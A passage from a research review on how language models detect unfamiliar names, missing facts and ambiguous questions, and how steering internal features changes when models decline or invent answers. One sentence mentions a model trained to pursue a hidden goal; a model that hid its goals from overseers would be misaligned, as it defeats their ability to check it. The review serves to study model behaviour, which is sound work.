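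In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The latents that worked across all four entity types were in the middle layers in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-entity latent is at layer 13. The top unknown-entity latent is at layer 15 and is active on altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men".

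Neither latent is a precise detector. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested both on 800 entities not used to select them and found an AUROC of 0.87 for the known-entity latent and 0.75 for the unknown-entity latent. Ferrando and colleagues tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent was active on 6% of the titles and the unknown-entity latent on 53%, so neither was active for many of the songs.

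Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the latents only track how predictable a token is, since the last word of a famous title is easier to guess from the words before it than the last word of an obscure one. On ordinary web text, they found almost no correlation between a latent's activity and the probability that the model had given the token. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity latent and zero for the unknown-entity latent.

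Predictability may explain part of the known-entity latent's behaviour. The correlation of 0.067 is weaker evidence against this than it looks, because the latent is active on only 0.6% of tokens. If the latent is simply on or off, that correlation means that the tokens it is active on are nearly 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the others.

### Steering the chat model

The next experiments used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues raised a latent by adding its direction to the hidden state at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. They multiplied the direction by 400 to 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the hidden state.

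The model was asked 100 questions about unknown entities and, without any edits, declined some of them. Raising the unknown-entity latent made it decline almost all of them, whatever the entity type. Raising the known-entity latent made it decline slightly less often than the unedited model. Changing the weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, which amounts to ablating that direction everywhere, made it decline far less often.

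Two results that readers often take from this study rest on less evidence. The first is that the unknown-entity latent makes the model decline questions about known people. For Gemma, the only evidence is one example about a famous basketball player. On Llama 3.1 8B, Ferrando and colleagues ran 100 questions about known entities, and the latent made abstention more frequent. The second result is that the known-entity latent makes the model invent facts. The evidence is the slight drop in abstention and one example, in which Gemma declined to answer about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown until the researchers increased the latent's activation. In Llama, the known-entity latent did not reduce abstention.

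The replies also varied with the strength of the edit. Without the edit, Gemma answered "Berlin" when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. At strengths of 200 and 300, it replied that it had no access to such information. At 500, within the range used for the main experiment, it called him a professional soccer player.

Che and Li repeated the main experiment on 400 questions with a steering multiple of 400, and used a language model to judge the replies. Steering raised abstention from 33% to 79%. The original scoring method, which searches replies for stock phrases, gave 92% for the same steered replies, so steering does increase abstention, but by less than first reported. It at least doubled each kind of abstention the judge identified: admitting ignorance, denying that the entity exists, claiming to lack access and refusing outright.

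### Why it matters that the latents came from the base model

Ferrando and colleagues chose the latents using a base model, which is trained only to predict text, and SAEs trained on that same model. The base model had not yet been trained to tell users when it lacks information, so the latents are unlikely to have originally represented a decision to decline to answer. Their presence in the base model suggests that it already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that chat training, which further trains a base model to respond to users, connected this distinction to abstention.

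The researchers chose these latents for how well they separate known from unknown names, and tested their effect on replies afterwards. This makes them a cleaner case than the answerability direction, which Lavi and colleagues selected for its effect on the reply.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a change during chat training that fits this account. They built a direction from the model's output vocabulary, pointing towards cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and away from confident ones such as "The". In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, questions about real entities lay further along this direction than questions about invented ones, so at least by this measure the model did not yet connect unfamiliar names with cautious replies. In the chat version the order was reversed.

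### The effect on attention to the name

Ferrando and colleagues also examined how the latents could affect factual answers. According to earlier research, when a model recalls a fact about a named entity, early attention heads combine information from the name's tokens into the hidden state at its last token. Later heads read the entity's attributes from that position and copy them to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

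They found the same arrangement in Gemma 2 by copying hidden states from prompts about known entities into prompts about unknown ones. Two attention heads in Gemma 2 2B, one at layer 18 and one at layer 20, were useful across entity types. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, these heads promoted words including "Raptors", "Clippers" and "NBA". Both heads attended more to the names of known entities.

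Raising the unknown-entity latent at the name's last token made later heads attend less to the name, even for known entities, and raising the known-entity latent made them attend more. The proposed mechanism is that unfamiliarity makes the heads that retrieve facts attend less to the name, so less information about the entity reaches the answer.

Ferrando and colleagues compared each familiarity latent with ten random latents over 100 prompts. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the familiarity latent had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction.

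| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity latent raises attention | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unknown-entity latent lowers attention | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is Gemma 2 9B, where the top unknown-entity latent had little effect, although the second-best one beat random latents in 9 of 10 tests. A larger gap in the argument is that reduced attention explains why the model fails to retrieve a fact but not why it declines to answer, since a model that retrieves nothing could just as well make something up. The experiments show that the latents affect both attention and abstention, but not whether one effect causes the other.

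### Setting the latents to values that occur naturally

Strong steering can work through pathways that the model does not normally use, so Che and Li compared the published steering with the latent's normal values. On 400 questions about unknown entities, the unknown-entity latent had a median value of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7. The published method raises it to about 118.

They then set the latent to chosen values at only the last token of the name. At 15.5, a high but natural value, abstention went from 37.0% to 38.5%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. At 118, it rose to 49.0%, a much smaller increase than the 46 points they got with the published method. That method also sets the latent to 118 at the name, but it edits the tokens after the name too. Most of the published effect probably comes from those later tokens, close to where the reply begins.

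A second experiment swapped latent values within 148 matched pairs of questions, each with one question about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. Without swaps, the chat model declined 45 of the known-entity questions and 86 of the unknown-entity ones. If a latent accounted for this difference, giving known-entity questions their partners' values should raise the number declined towards 86, and the reverse swap should lower it towards 45. Che and Li also made these swaps with a difference-in-means direction fitted to other entities.

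| Value swapped | Known-entity questions declined | Unknown-entity questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 86 |
| Unknown-entity latent | 50 | 83 |
| Known-entity latent | 47 | 78 |
| Difference-in-means direction | 56 | 61 |

None of the four changes from swapping a latent was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. The 95% interval for the unknown-entity latent's effect on known-entity questions extends to about a third of the natural difference. Changing the difference-in-means direction had a larger effect, especially when the unknown value was removed. This suggests that the model has a familiarity signal and that each latent captures only part of it, as Heindrich and colleagues suspected of answerability latents.

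Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern with its own difference-in-means direction. The model declined 120 of 400 questions about known entities and 299 of 400 about unknown ones. Inserting the unknown value raised the number declined for known entities to 280, but removing it lowered the number for unknown entities only to 287. In Llama, the signal at the name is therefore nearly sufficient to cause abstention but hardly necessary. Later layers may compensate for its loss, or other tokens may carry the same information.

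Che and Li's results also cast doubt on the attention-based mechanism. They asked 500 questions twice, once with a common name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free*, and once with a rare alias, such as BFP4F. Accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the alias recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-entity latent's value recovered none. If natural changes in this latent controlled how well the model retrieves facts, copying its value should have recovered some of the gain.

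However, extreme steering alone does not explain the attention results. Ferrando and colleagues used a steering multiplier of 100 in their comparisons with random latents. By Che and Li's measurements, that raises the unknown-entity latent by about 28, to around the top of its natural range. The latent may well influence attention at naturally occurring values while having little effect on the final reply.

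The ablation result also still holds, because Che and Li edited only one token at one layer, whereas the altered weights blocked the direction everywhere. In their control experiment on instructions to refuse, removing a refusal direction at a single place reduced refusals by 5 or 6 percentage points, and removing it everywhere reduced them by 45. The model may therefore rely on the unknown-entity direction across many tokens and layers. But blocking a direction everywhere also removes anything else the model writes along it, so the ablation is not evidence about familiarity alone.

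### Other models and languages

Most of the models that researchers have examined have a familiarity signal, but its control over abstention is much less consistent, even within Gemma 2 2B. Galeone and colleagues found a latent at layer 22 that was active on 88% of questions about invented entities and none about real ones. Multiplying its activity by up to 50 did not change how often the model declined to answer. They tested only 50 questions of each kind. Some of the difference in activity may also come from how invented names look, because the length of a name token's vector before any layer had processed it was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly.

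The largest model tested is Qwen3.6-27B. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found that the model's best latent for separating known from unknown entities, at layer 31, had an AUROC of 0.81. As in Gemma, the signal was strongest in the middle layers. A linear probe reached 0.89, but the margins of error overlapped. Steering with a single latent did not change when the model declined to answer.

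Removing 200 selected latents at once had a far larger effect than removing 200 random ones, but it made the model worse. Wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, and correct answers fell from 8% to zero. Only 8% of answers were correct at the start, so these "known" entities hardly met Ferrando and colleagues' definition of known. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the model handles names it can reliably answer questions about.

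Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, got more favourable results without an SAE. They asked Llama 3 8B about real and invented entities in eight categories, including celebrities, proteins, airports and medical conditions. They took the layer 14 hidden state at the end of each prompt and extracted a direction from the differences between the two groups. A classifier trained on celebrities was between 91.5% and 99% accurate on each of the other seven categories. Training on some categories gave much worse results. For example, a classifier trained on medical questions was only 50% to 58% accurate on the others, where guessing would score 50%.

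Steering with the celebrity direction reduced the number of invented answers in the other categories, and moderate steering left answers about real entities mostly intact. At extreme strengths, the model also answered that it didn't know real entities. Ardoin and colleagues repeated their findings in two Qwen2.5 models and in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention heads, so the signal in that model can't work by reducing attention to a name.

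However, their direction may represent something other than familiarity. When they trained the classifier on questions that named an entity but required no knowledge of it, such as what the last letter of "Marie Curie" is, it performed close to chance on the original questions. If the direction represented only familiarity, the classifier should still have worked. A direction read at the end of the prompt seems to reflect whether the question requires knowledge that the model lacks, and may already include the model's choice of how to respond.

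Very little evidence comes from languages other than English. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, an informal experiment posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, used five pairs of prompts in English and three in Arabic. It used transcoders, sparse networks that approximate a model's MLPs, instead of SAEs. The base model's predictions differed between known and unknown names in both languages. Activating 4,697 features specific to Michael Jordan in a prompt about the fictional Michael Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 8.7%, and doubling their strength raised it to 12.5%. In Arabic, the probability of the word for "ball" rose from 18.7% to 28.0%, then fell to 5.2% when the strength doubled.

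These results provide little evidence about familiarity. Features specific to Jordan presumably include facts about him, so activating them could raise the probability of "basketball" without making Batkin seem familiar. Removing them lowered that probability for Jordan by about 30 percentage points, about as much as removing the same number of random features. Removing 106 features shared by three known people had less effect than removing 535 random ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known names suppress a default tendency to decline. The base model has no such tendency, so the experiment can't show whether Arabic names affect abstention differently.

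One of its Arabic prompts illustrates that familiarity is an imperfect guide to accuracy. When the model had to complete a sentence about which city the Eiffel Tower is in, its top prediction was Dubai, at 31.9%.

### Latents that predict a wrong answer

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that predict errors. They used chat models and kept only the questions the models answered, correctly or incorrectly. They read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the reply, instead of at the name.

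They compared how strongly each latent was active, rather than how often, because a model might be slightly unsure even when it answers correctly. For each latent, they divided the difference between its average activity on correct and incorrect answers by the standard error of that difference. As before, they ranked each latent by its weakest result across entity types.

The best latent in Gemma 2B, which is from the generation before Gemma 2, predicted errors on new questions with an AUROC of 0.73. This figure excludes questions about players because the model declined to answer almost all of them. Two latents in Gemma 2 9B showed a similar separation. An AUROC of 0.73 is too low to rely on for any one answer, but it shows that some information about a coming error is present before the model writes anything.

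In ordinary text, this latent is most active on statements that something has not been disclosed or settled, such as that the cause of a fire remains under investigation or that a patient's condition was not released. These statements describe unavailable information and don't need an unfamiliar name, so they are closer to answerability than to entity familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues did not test the latent on passages with a missing fact. That test would show whether it responds to missing facts as well as unfamiliar entities.

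## How recognising a name switches off the default to decline

Ferrando and colleagues found latents for familiar and unfamiliar names in Gemma, and showed that strong steering along them changes how often the model declines. They did not trace the steps in between. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In their account, features that promote declining are on by default whenever Claude replies as an assistant. A familiar name activates other features that switch them off, while an unfamiliar name leaves them on.

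### From an unknown name to an apology

The researchers first gave Claude the fragment "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant. Claude continued with "Pickleball". Such a fragment is usually followed by the name of a sport, so a model trained to predict text will guess one. When the researchers asked the same question in a user's message and requested a one-word answer, Claude apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

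They then built an attribution graph for the first token of the apology, using the method of Ameisen and colleagues and a replacement model with 30 million features. They traced the influences on that token backwards, removed the weak ones and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

The graph contained two competing pathways. In one, features related to sports pushed Claude towards naming a sport. The other, which was stronger, pushed it towards the apology and centred on a group that the researchers called "can't answer" features. In sample texts, these features are active where an assistant challenges the premise of a question or says it has too little information to reply.

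Two sets of features fed into the "can't answer" features. One set is active on almost any text in the conversation format, so it pushes Claude towards declining whatever the question. The other set, the "unfamiliar name" features, received input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names. Neither set depends on evidence that Batkin is unknown. Claude seems to treat a name as unfamiliar until something overrides that default.

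To find what cancels the default to decline, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude the same question about Michael Jordan, and it answered "Basketball". The "can't answer" features they had found with Batkin were now weak or inactive. The researchers traced what acted on these features in the Jordan prompt. Features specific to Jordan activated two other groups, "known entity" and "known answer", which inhibited the "can't answer" features.

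The table illustrates this with invented numbers, for a feature that is active if its total input is above zero.

| Input to a "can't answer" feature | Batkin | Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation format | +4 | +4 |
| Unfamiliar name | +3 | 0 |
| Known entity or known answer | 0 | −6 |
| Total | +7 | −2 |

The real graphs are far larger than this and still incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. They warn that even in those cases they recovered only a small fraction of the mechanism.

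### What Claude said when the researchers changed the features

The researchers tested their account by changing features inside Claude. Two of the tests used a second question, which asked Claude to name one paper by either Andrej Karpathy, who is famous for his work on deep learning, or Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and a co-author of the study. Claude normally named a paper for Karpathy but declined to name one for Batson.

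| Question about | Change to the features | Claude's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | "Known answer" and "known entity" raised | A seemingly random sport, chess among them |
| Michael Jordan | "Known answer" inhibited | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan | "Unfamiliar name" raised | No refusal |
| Josh Batson | "Known answer" raised | An invented answer, with a stronger effect at higher strengths |
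| Andrej Karpathy | "Known answer" inhibited | A refusal, once the inhibition was strong enough |

Four of the five results fit the account. Claude's replies are better evidence here than the accompanying changes in other features. The intervention holds features in the earlier layers at fixed values, which guarantees that some of the features they act on will change as the graph predicts, but doesn't guarantee what Claude writes.

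The failure with Jordan's name does not refute the circuit, because the "known answer" features were still on and inhibiting. In the invented example, an extra +3 from "unfamiliar name" raises the total from −2 to only +1, which may be too weak to outweigh "Basketball". But it means nobody has shown that the "unfamiliar name" features are enough to make Claude decline. There is much better evidence for the features that switch declining off.

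The changes were also large compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. The features might also have little effect at their normal levels, as Che and Li found for Gemma's unknown-entity latent.

There is less evidence that the "can't answer" features are active by default than that recognising a name inhibits them. The researchers found a link from the conversation format to these features in graphs for a few prompts, then inferred that it operates in every conversation. Elsewhere in the paper, they test a similar claim directly in a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. A feature related to that goal was active on all 100 short messages with the conversation format and on one of the 100 without it. They don't report a similar count for the "can't answer" features.

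The claim that chat training created the default is also an inference. It fits the contrast between "Pickleball" and the apology, and the evidence from Gemma's base model.

### How a familiar name leads to an invented answer

Claude attributed the paper "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" to Karpathy. It is a landmark in his field, but he did not write it.

Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they inhibited the features for declining. For Batson, none of the "known answer" features were active, and Claude replied that it had no reliable information. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude recognised Karpathy's name and wrongly treated this as a sign that it could answer the question. With declining suppressed, it produced the most plausible title it could,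 based on what it had learned about his field.

If this is right, Claude has one process for estimating whether it can answer and another for working out the answer, and the estimate can be wrong. The inhibition experiment supports part of the explanation by showing that Claude would have declined without the "known answer" features. However, inhibiting the same features also made Claude unsure about Jordan's sport, which it does know, so the experiment shows that these features permit both right and wrong answers. It can't show how many of Claude's invented answers arise this way. Measuring that would require comparing the features' activity across many familiar names, using one fact that Claude knows about each name and one that it doesn't.

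The "known answer" features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, perhaps only because Jordan is more famous. The difference may also mean that Claude had some information about the missing fact and that the inhibition started too easily. Lindsey and colleagues note that these features appear to be more general than a detector of familiar names, and they leave open how Claude determines that it knows an answer.

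### Knowing of an entity and knowing a fact about it

A detector that uses only an entity's name must give the same result for every question about that entity. Gottesman and Geva (2024) built and tested such a detector in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. They gave a model the words "This document describes" followed by a name, and averaged the hidden states at the name's last token from three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model. They then trained a probe on this average to predict what share of questions about the entity the model would answer correctly.

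The study used 3,472 entities with about five questions each. Across six models, predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with actual accuracy, compared with at most 0.32 for the entity's Wikipedia page views. In the two models where the study checked, the probe's score was lower for entities on which the model more often replied with something like "I don't know". This is consistent with models declining partly based on how they represent the name.

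A correlation of 0.65 accounts for about 42% of the variation in accuracy between entities, and the probe can't predict how accuracy varies between facts about the same entity. In Gottesman and Geva's example, the probe may predict that a model will be right about Napoleon 55% of the time, but not whether it can name the military academy he attended.

They also found that a model can lose access to facts while its representation of the name hardly changes. Training LLaMA2 7B further on text about one entity made it worse at questions about others. They selected 85 of these other entities for which accuracy had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24 while the probe's score had barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.49. Copying the name's hidden states from a middle layer to the second-to-last one, which skipped the layers between, restored accuracy to nearly its old level. The hidden states still contained the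 facts, but the later layers had stopped turning them into answers. A default to decline that familiarity switches off would have let the model answer all these questions.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied wrong answers that a model draws from what it has learned about a familiar name. They call these associated hallucinations. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often appear together in its training text. They call a wrong answer unassociated if it has no such link to the name, as when the model gives "Portland" as the birthplace of the obscure Brenda Johnston.

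To sort 12,293 responses from LLaMA-3-8B, they blocked attention to the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated one otherwise. There were 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. They fitted detectors to tell each kind of hallucination from correct answers, and the table shows the detectors' AUROC.

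| Detector | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, and only slightly whether what it recalls is true. To train the model to decline, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, paired with replies that declined to answer, and 1,000 questions it had answered correctly, paired with the correct answers. It then declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it used to get right. The training therefore did not teach the model to distinguish associated hallucinations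 from correct answers. Training on associated hallucinations instead raised the rate of declining on them to only 33%.

Some of this resemblance comes from how the errors are sorted. Associated hallucinations are defined as errors in which the model relies on the name at least as heavily as it does in a typical correct answer, so it would be surprising if the model's internal processing differed much between the two. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention results, though they found the same resemblance when they disrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token.

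Associated hallucinations were also less common, making up 16% of all wrong answers. Even among the most-viewed subjects, 14% of responses were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated. Many errors about well-known names might therefore be detectable. The 0.93 in the table doesn't prove this, because page views alone reach 0.87 and most of the probe's score could come from how famous the subject is. Testing the probe only on famous subjects would settle this.

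*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) ran a small version of that test on four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The models answered one-sentence questions about who 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes were. Linear probes separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 or more. A measure of how widely activity was spread across the MLP units separated famous athletes from obscure real ones nearly as well, so strange-looking names don't explain the result.

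Even the smallest model recognised the names of the 42 famous athletes, but it gave fully correct answers about none of them. The largest gave fully correct answers about 19. Under a more lenient standard, the smallest was correct about 6 and the largest about 33. Typically the model identified the person correctly and then invented an achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

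Among the famous athletes, a probe for correct answers reached an AUROC of 0.93 in the largest model. Brzezinka calls this only suggestive, because results varied between models and scoring rules and one probe did worse than chance selection would allow. The study's 42 names are too few to show whether there is a reliable signal for a missing fact.

Models also make the opposite error and answer questions about names they have never seen. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four chat models for 15 kinds of fact about invented subjects. The models often answered anyway, and did so more for kinds of fact where a single linear map roughly converts the model's vector for any subject into its vector for the answer (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). A likely reason is that such a map produces an answer for any subject, real or invented. Where no such map exists, the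 model needs information about the particular subject, and lacking that information may make it more likely to decline.

Familiarity with the name does not easily explain this on its own. The result fits better with the competition between two pathways that Lindsey and colleagues found. A question that makes some answer easy to produce strengthens the answering pathway, which may then outweigh the "can't answer" features even when no familiar name is inhibiting them.

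### Whether other models decline by default

Claude's default to decline is far from universal. An audit of 2,520 answers from Brzezinka's models found only two refusals and one hedged reply, although two-thirds of the questions were about obscure or invented athletes. These models distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones almost perfectly, but this doesn't lead them to decline. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that models also differed when asked about people and projects of varying fame. Some often replied that they didn't know the name, while others never did and wrote a confident biography every time.

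Qwen3-1.7B seems to answer unless a cue makes it decline, which is the reverse of Claude's default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked it 153 questions about obscure facts that were probably in its training data, such as who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen got about two-thirds of them wrong and declined none. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. Kazei also searched for an SAE latent specific to invented answers and found none, as one would expect if the model produces them through its ordinary answering process when the fact is missing.

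Kazei steered Qwen along a direction that separates refusals from wrong answers. Adding the direction made every reply open like a refusal, but only about a third ended up refusing, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without steering, produced the same proportion of refusals. Subtracting the direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers unchanged. The direction therefore controls how the reply begins, and the model's knowledge of the fact lies elsewhere.

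Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared answering and declining in ten chat models from five families. Some of their questions came with a passage that lacked the necessary fact, and others had no definite answer. They measured each model's preference just before it began to reply:

margin = highest score of a token that starts an answer − highest score of a token that starts an abstention

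A positive margin favours answering. Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on one unanswerable question, so the most likely answering token was about 26 times as probable as the most likely abstaining token. Because the residual stream is a sum, the researchers could split the margin into contributions from each attention head and MLP.

Even when a model declined, the contributions favoured answering through the first 80% of its layers, and the margin in favour of answering turned sharply negative only after that. When a model wrongly answered, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through its layers, and the late push towards declining was too weak to reverse it. Tripling the output of the components that promote declining reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0%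 to 41.5%.

This looks like the reverse of Claude's circuit, in which the push to decline comes first and knowledge removes it, but the two studies measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues count each component's direct effect on the first token of the reply, so an early default that worked by activating later features would show up in their sums as a late contribution. Without any intervention, these models would also have declined about a third of the answerable questions, so they don't simply lean towards answering.

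One of their results also makes the components' roles less clear. Removing the components that promote answering made a model decline less often, when it should have made it decline more. The removal flipped 31.7% of decisions from declining to answering and 3.4% the other way. Those components apparently also help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

### What else might reach the features for declining

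In Claude, the features that recognise a name are separate from those that make it decline to answer, and the first group inhibits the second. For this one condition, then, a detector feeds a separate decision. Unlike in the simplest version of this arrangement, the best-supported detector responds to what the model knows and prevents declining. A condition such as a missing fact might therefore not need its own detector. If nothing in the passage activated the "known answer" features, Claude would decline by default.

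Lindsey and colleagues did not test whether the "can't answer" features also become active when a passage omits a fact or a question has two readings. All their questions in this part of the study depended on a person's name. Two observations hint that the features serve more than unfamiliar names. In the sample texts, an assistant questions a premise or lacks information. And when the researchers inhibited "known answer", Claude sometimes replied "Underspecified" about Michael Jordan, a word that fits an ambiguous question better than one about a famous athlete. To find out, a researcher would have to give Claude the passage that omits the bridge's cost, or ask when *Casino Royale* came out, and check whether the same features become active.

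Nguyen and colleagues come closer to such a test in open models, because they report one set of components per model for both questions with missing facts and questions that nobody can answer. But that set could contain different components for each kind of question, so we still don't know whether a model declines both through the same mechanism.

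## Signals that a question has more than one reading

A model can know every relevant fact and still be unable to give a single right answer. Even if it has learned the release dates of all the films called *Casino Royale*, it can't tell which one the user means. Studies of ambiguity often merge three situations:

- A name or phrase has several referents. "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" could be about basketball or baseball.
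- A question lacks a qualifier, usually a time or place. "Who was the president in 1989?" has a different answer for each country.
- A request lacks a detail about what the user needs. For example, someone asks for Mother's Day gift ideas without mentioning the mother's interests or a budget.

All three examples come from Zhang, Duan and colleagues' *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025). When the ambiguity comes from a name or a qualifier, the model could list the readings and answer each one. A request for gift ideas has no fixed list of readings, but a general answer may be good enough. Sometimes no general answer is safe, as when a dog's owner asks for a dose without giving the dog's weight. That request can't be answered as it stands, so this kind of ambiguity overlaps with missing information.

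The three kinds should also produce signals at different tokens. A signal that "All-Star game" is ambiguous can appear at the phrase itself, but a signal that the country is missing can appear only at the end of the question, because until then the next words might still supply it.

### One coordinate that separates ambiguous questions from clear ones

Zhang and colleagues studied the chat versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B. They used two datasets, which cover missing qualifiers and names with several referents, but not requests that lack a detail. In AmbigQA, annotators found Google queries with several plausible readings and rewrote each query once per reading. One rewrite of the All-Star question is "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?" SituatedQA has questions whose answers depend on time or place, and its clear versions state the time or place.

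The researchers averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in each prompt, by default at layer 14. They fitted probes to 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions from each dataset and tested them on 1,000 of each. They then searched in four steps for the "neurons" that carried the signal. Here a "neuron" is one coordinate of the hidden state, which has 4,096 coordinates in Mistral 7B, rather than the usual unit inside an MLP.

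1. Fit a probe to all the coordinates and rank them by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign.
2. Add random noise to the top-ranked coordinates and measure how far the probe's accuracy falls.
3. Choose the number of coordinates that gives the largest drop. This was one for Mistral and Gemma, and three for Llama.
4. Fit a new probe that sees only those coordinates.

The table gives the accuracy of both probes. The search selected the same coordinates on both datasets.

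| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected coordinates | 2070 | 788, 1384, 4062 | 1995 |
| AmbigQA, all coordinates | 93.3% | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| AmbigQA, selected only | 90.3% | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| SituatedQA, all coordinates | 94.1% | 95.4% | 97.1% |
| SituatedQA, selected only | 92.4% | 94.0% | 96.9% |

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues used several prompts to ask the model whether a question was ambiguous or to invite it to seek clarification. They also measured how much the model's uncertainty fell after it rewrote the question. These methods were 47% to 62% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

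The signal appeared in the early layers, with accuracy levelling off before layer 5 in all three models. In Gemma, accuracy with the single coordinate passed 90% by layer 2. Probes fitted to the selected coordinates on one dataset also worked well on the other.

### What the selected coordinates may be measuring

The noise test adds little to the ranking, because noise of a given size disturbs a probe most where its weights are largest. The test also adds noise to the probe's input rather than to the running model, so it can't show that the model relies on these coordinates.

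The refitted probes are better evidence because they show that a single number can separate the two sets of questions, but that number might differ between the sets for reasons other than ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues made every clear question by adding words to an ambiguous one, so the clear questions are longer, and there is a specific reason to suspect that Mistral's coordinate measures length.

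Coordinate 2070 of Mistral 7B's hidden states was already known to hold extremely large values. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few values in a model's hidden states are typically above 100 and about 1,000 times the median. They occur in a few fixed coordinates and at only a few tokens, such as the first token and full stops. These values hardly depend on the text. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. Sun and colleagues concluded that such values act as built-in constants.

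If one token holds a large constant and the others hold values near zero, averaging over the tokens turns that constant into a measure of length:

average ≈ constant / number of tokens

Suppose the constant is 400. An 8-token question then averages 50, and a 10-token rewrite averages 40. A probe could separate the two without any information about what they mean.

The layers also fit this explanation. Massive activations arise in layer 2 of both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B (Oh, Shin and Oh, *House of Cards*, 2024), shortly before the ambiguity probes reach full accuracy. In Gemma 7B, by contrast, the hidden state at the first token is already large at the start of the network, according to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025). Gemma is also the model in which a single coordinate worked by layer 2.

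This explanation is an inference that Zhang and colleagues did not test. The coordinate number matches only for Mistral, and Sun and colleagues identified it in earlier versions of that model. Length alone may also not be enough to reach 90% accuracy, since some ambiguous questions are longer than some clear ones. Still, a property as abstract as ambiguity would more likely be spread over many coordinates than sit in one, whereas massive activations are known to be concentrated in very few.

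Zhang and colleagues ran no control that rules out length or wording, such as a classifier that uses only the words or a comparison between questions of equal length. Transfer between the datasets doesn't rule out length either, because the clear questions are longer in both. The small probes also classified as clear 89% to 99% of 1,000 mostly clear trivia questions from TriviaQA. But trivia questions tend to be longer than search queries, so a length detector would do well on them too.

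Better controls for length would be easy to run. A length detector should wrongly flag a short, clear question such as "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" as ambiguous, and it should pass an ambiguous question as clear once uninformative words are added. Reading the last token instead of an average would remove the coordinate's arithmetic link to length. The direction from Itai and colleagues' minimal pairs separated ambiguous from clear questions only weakly in the middle layers, so some of the accuracy in the table may well come from length or wording.

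### From answering to abstaining

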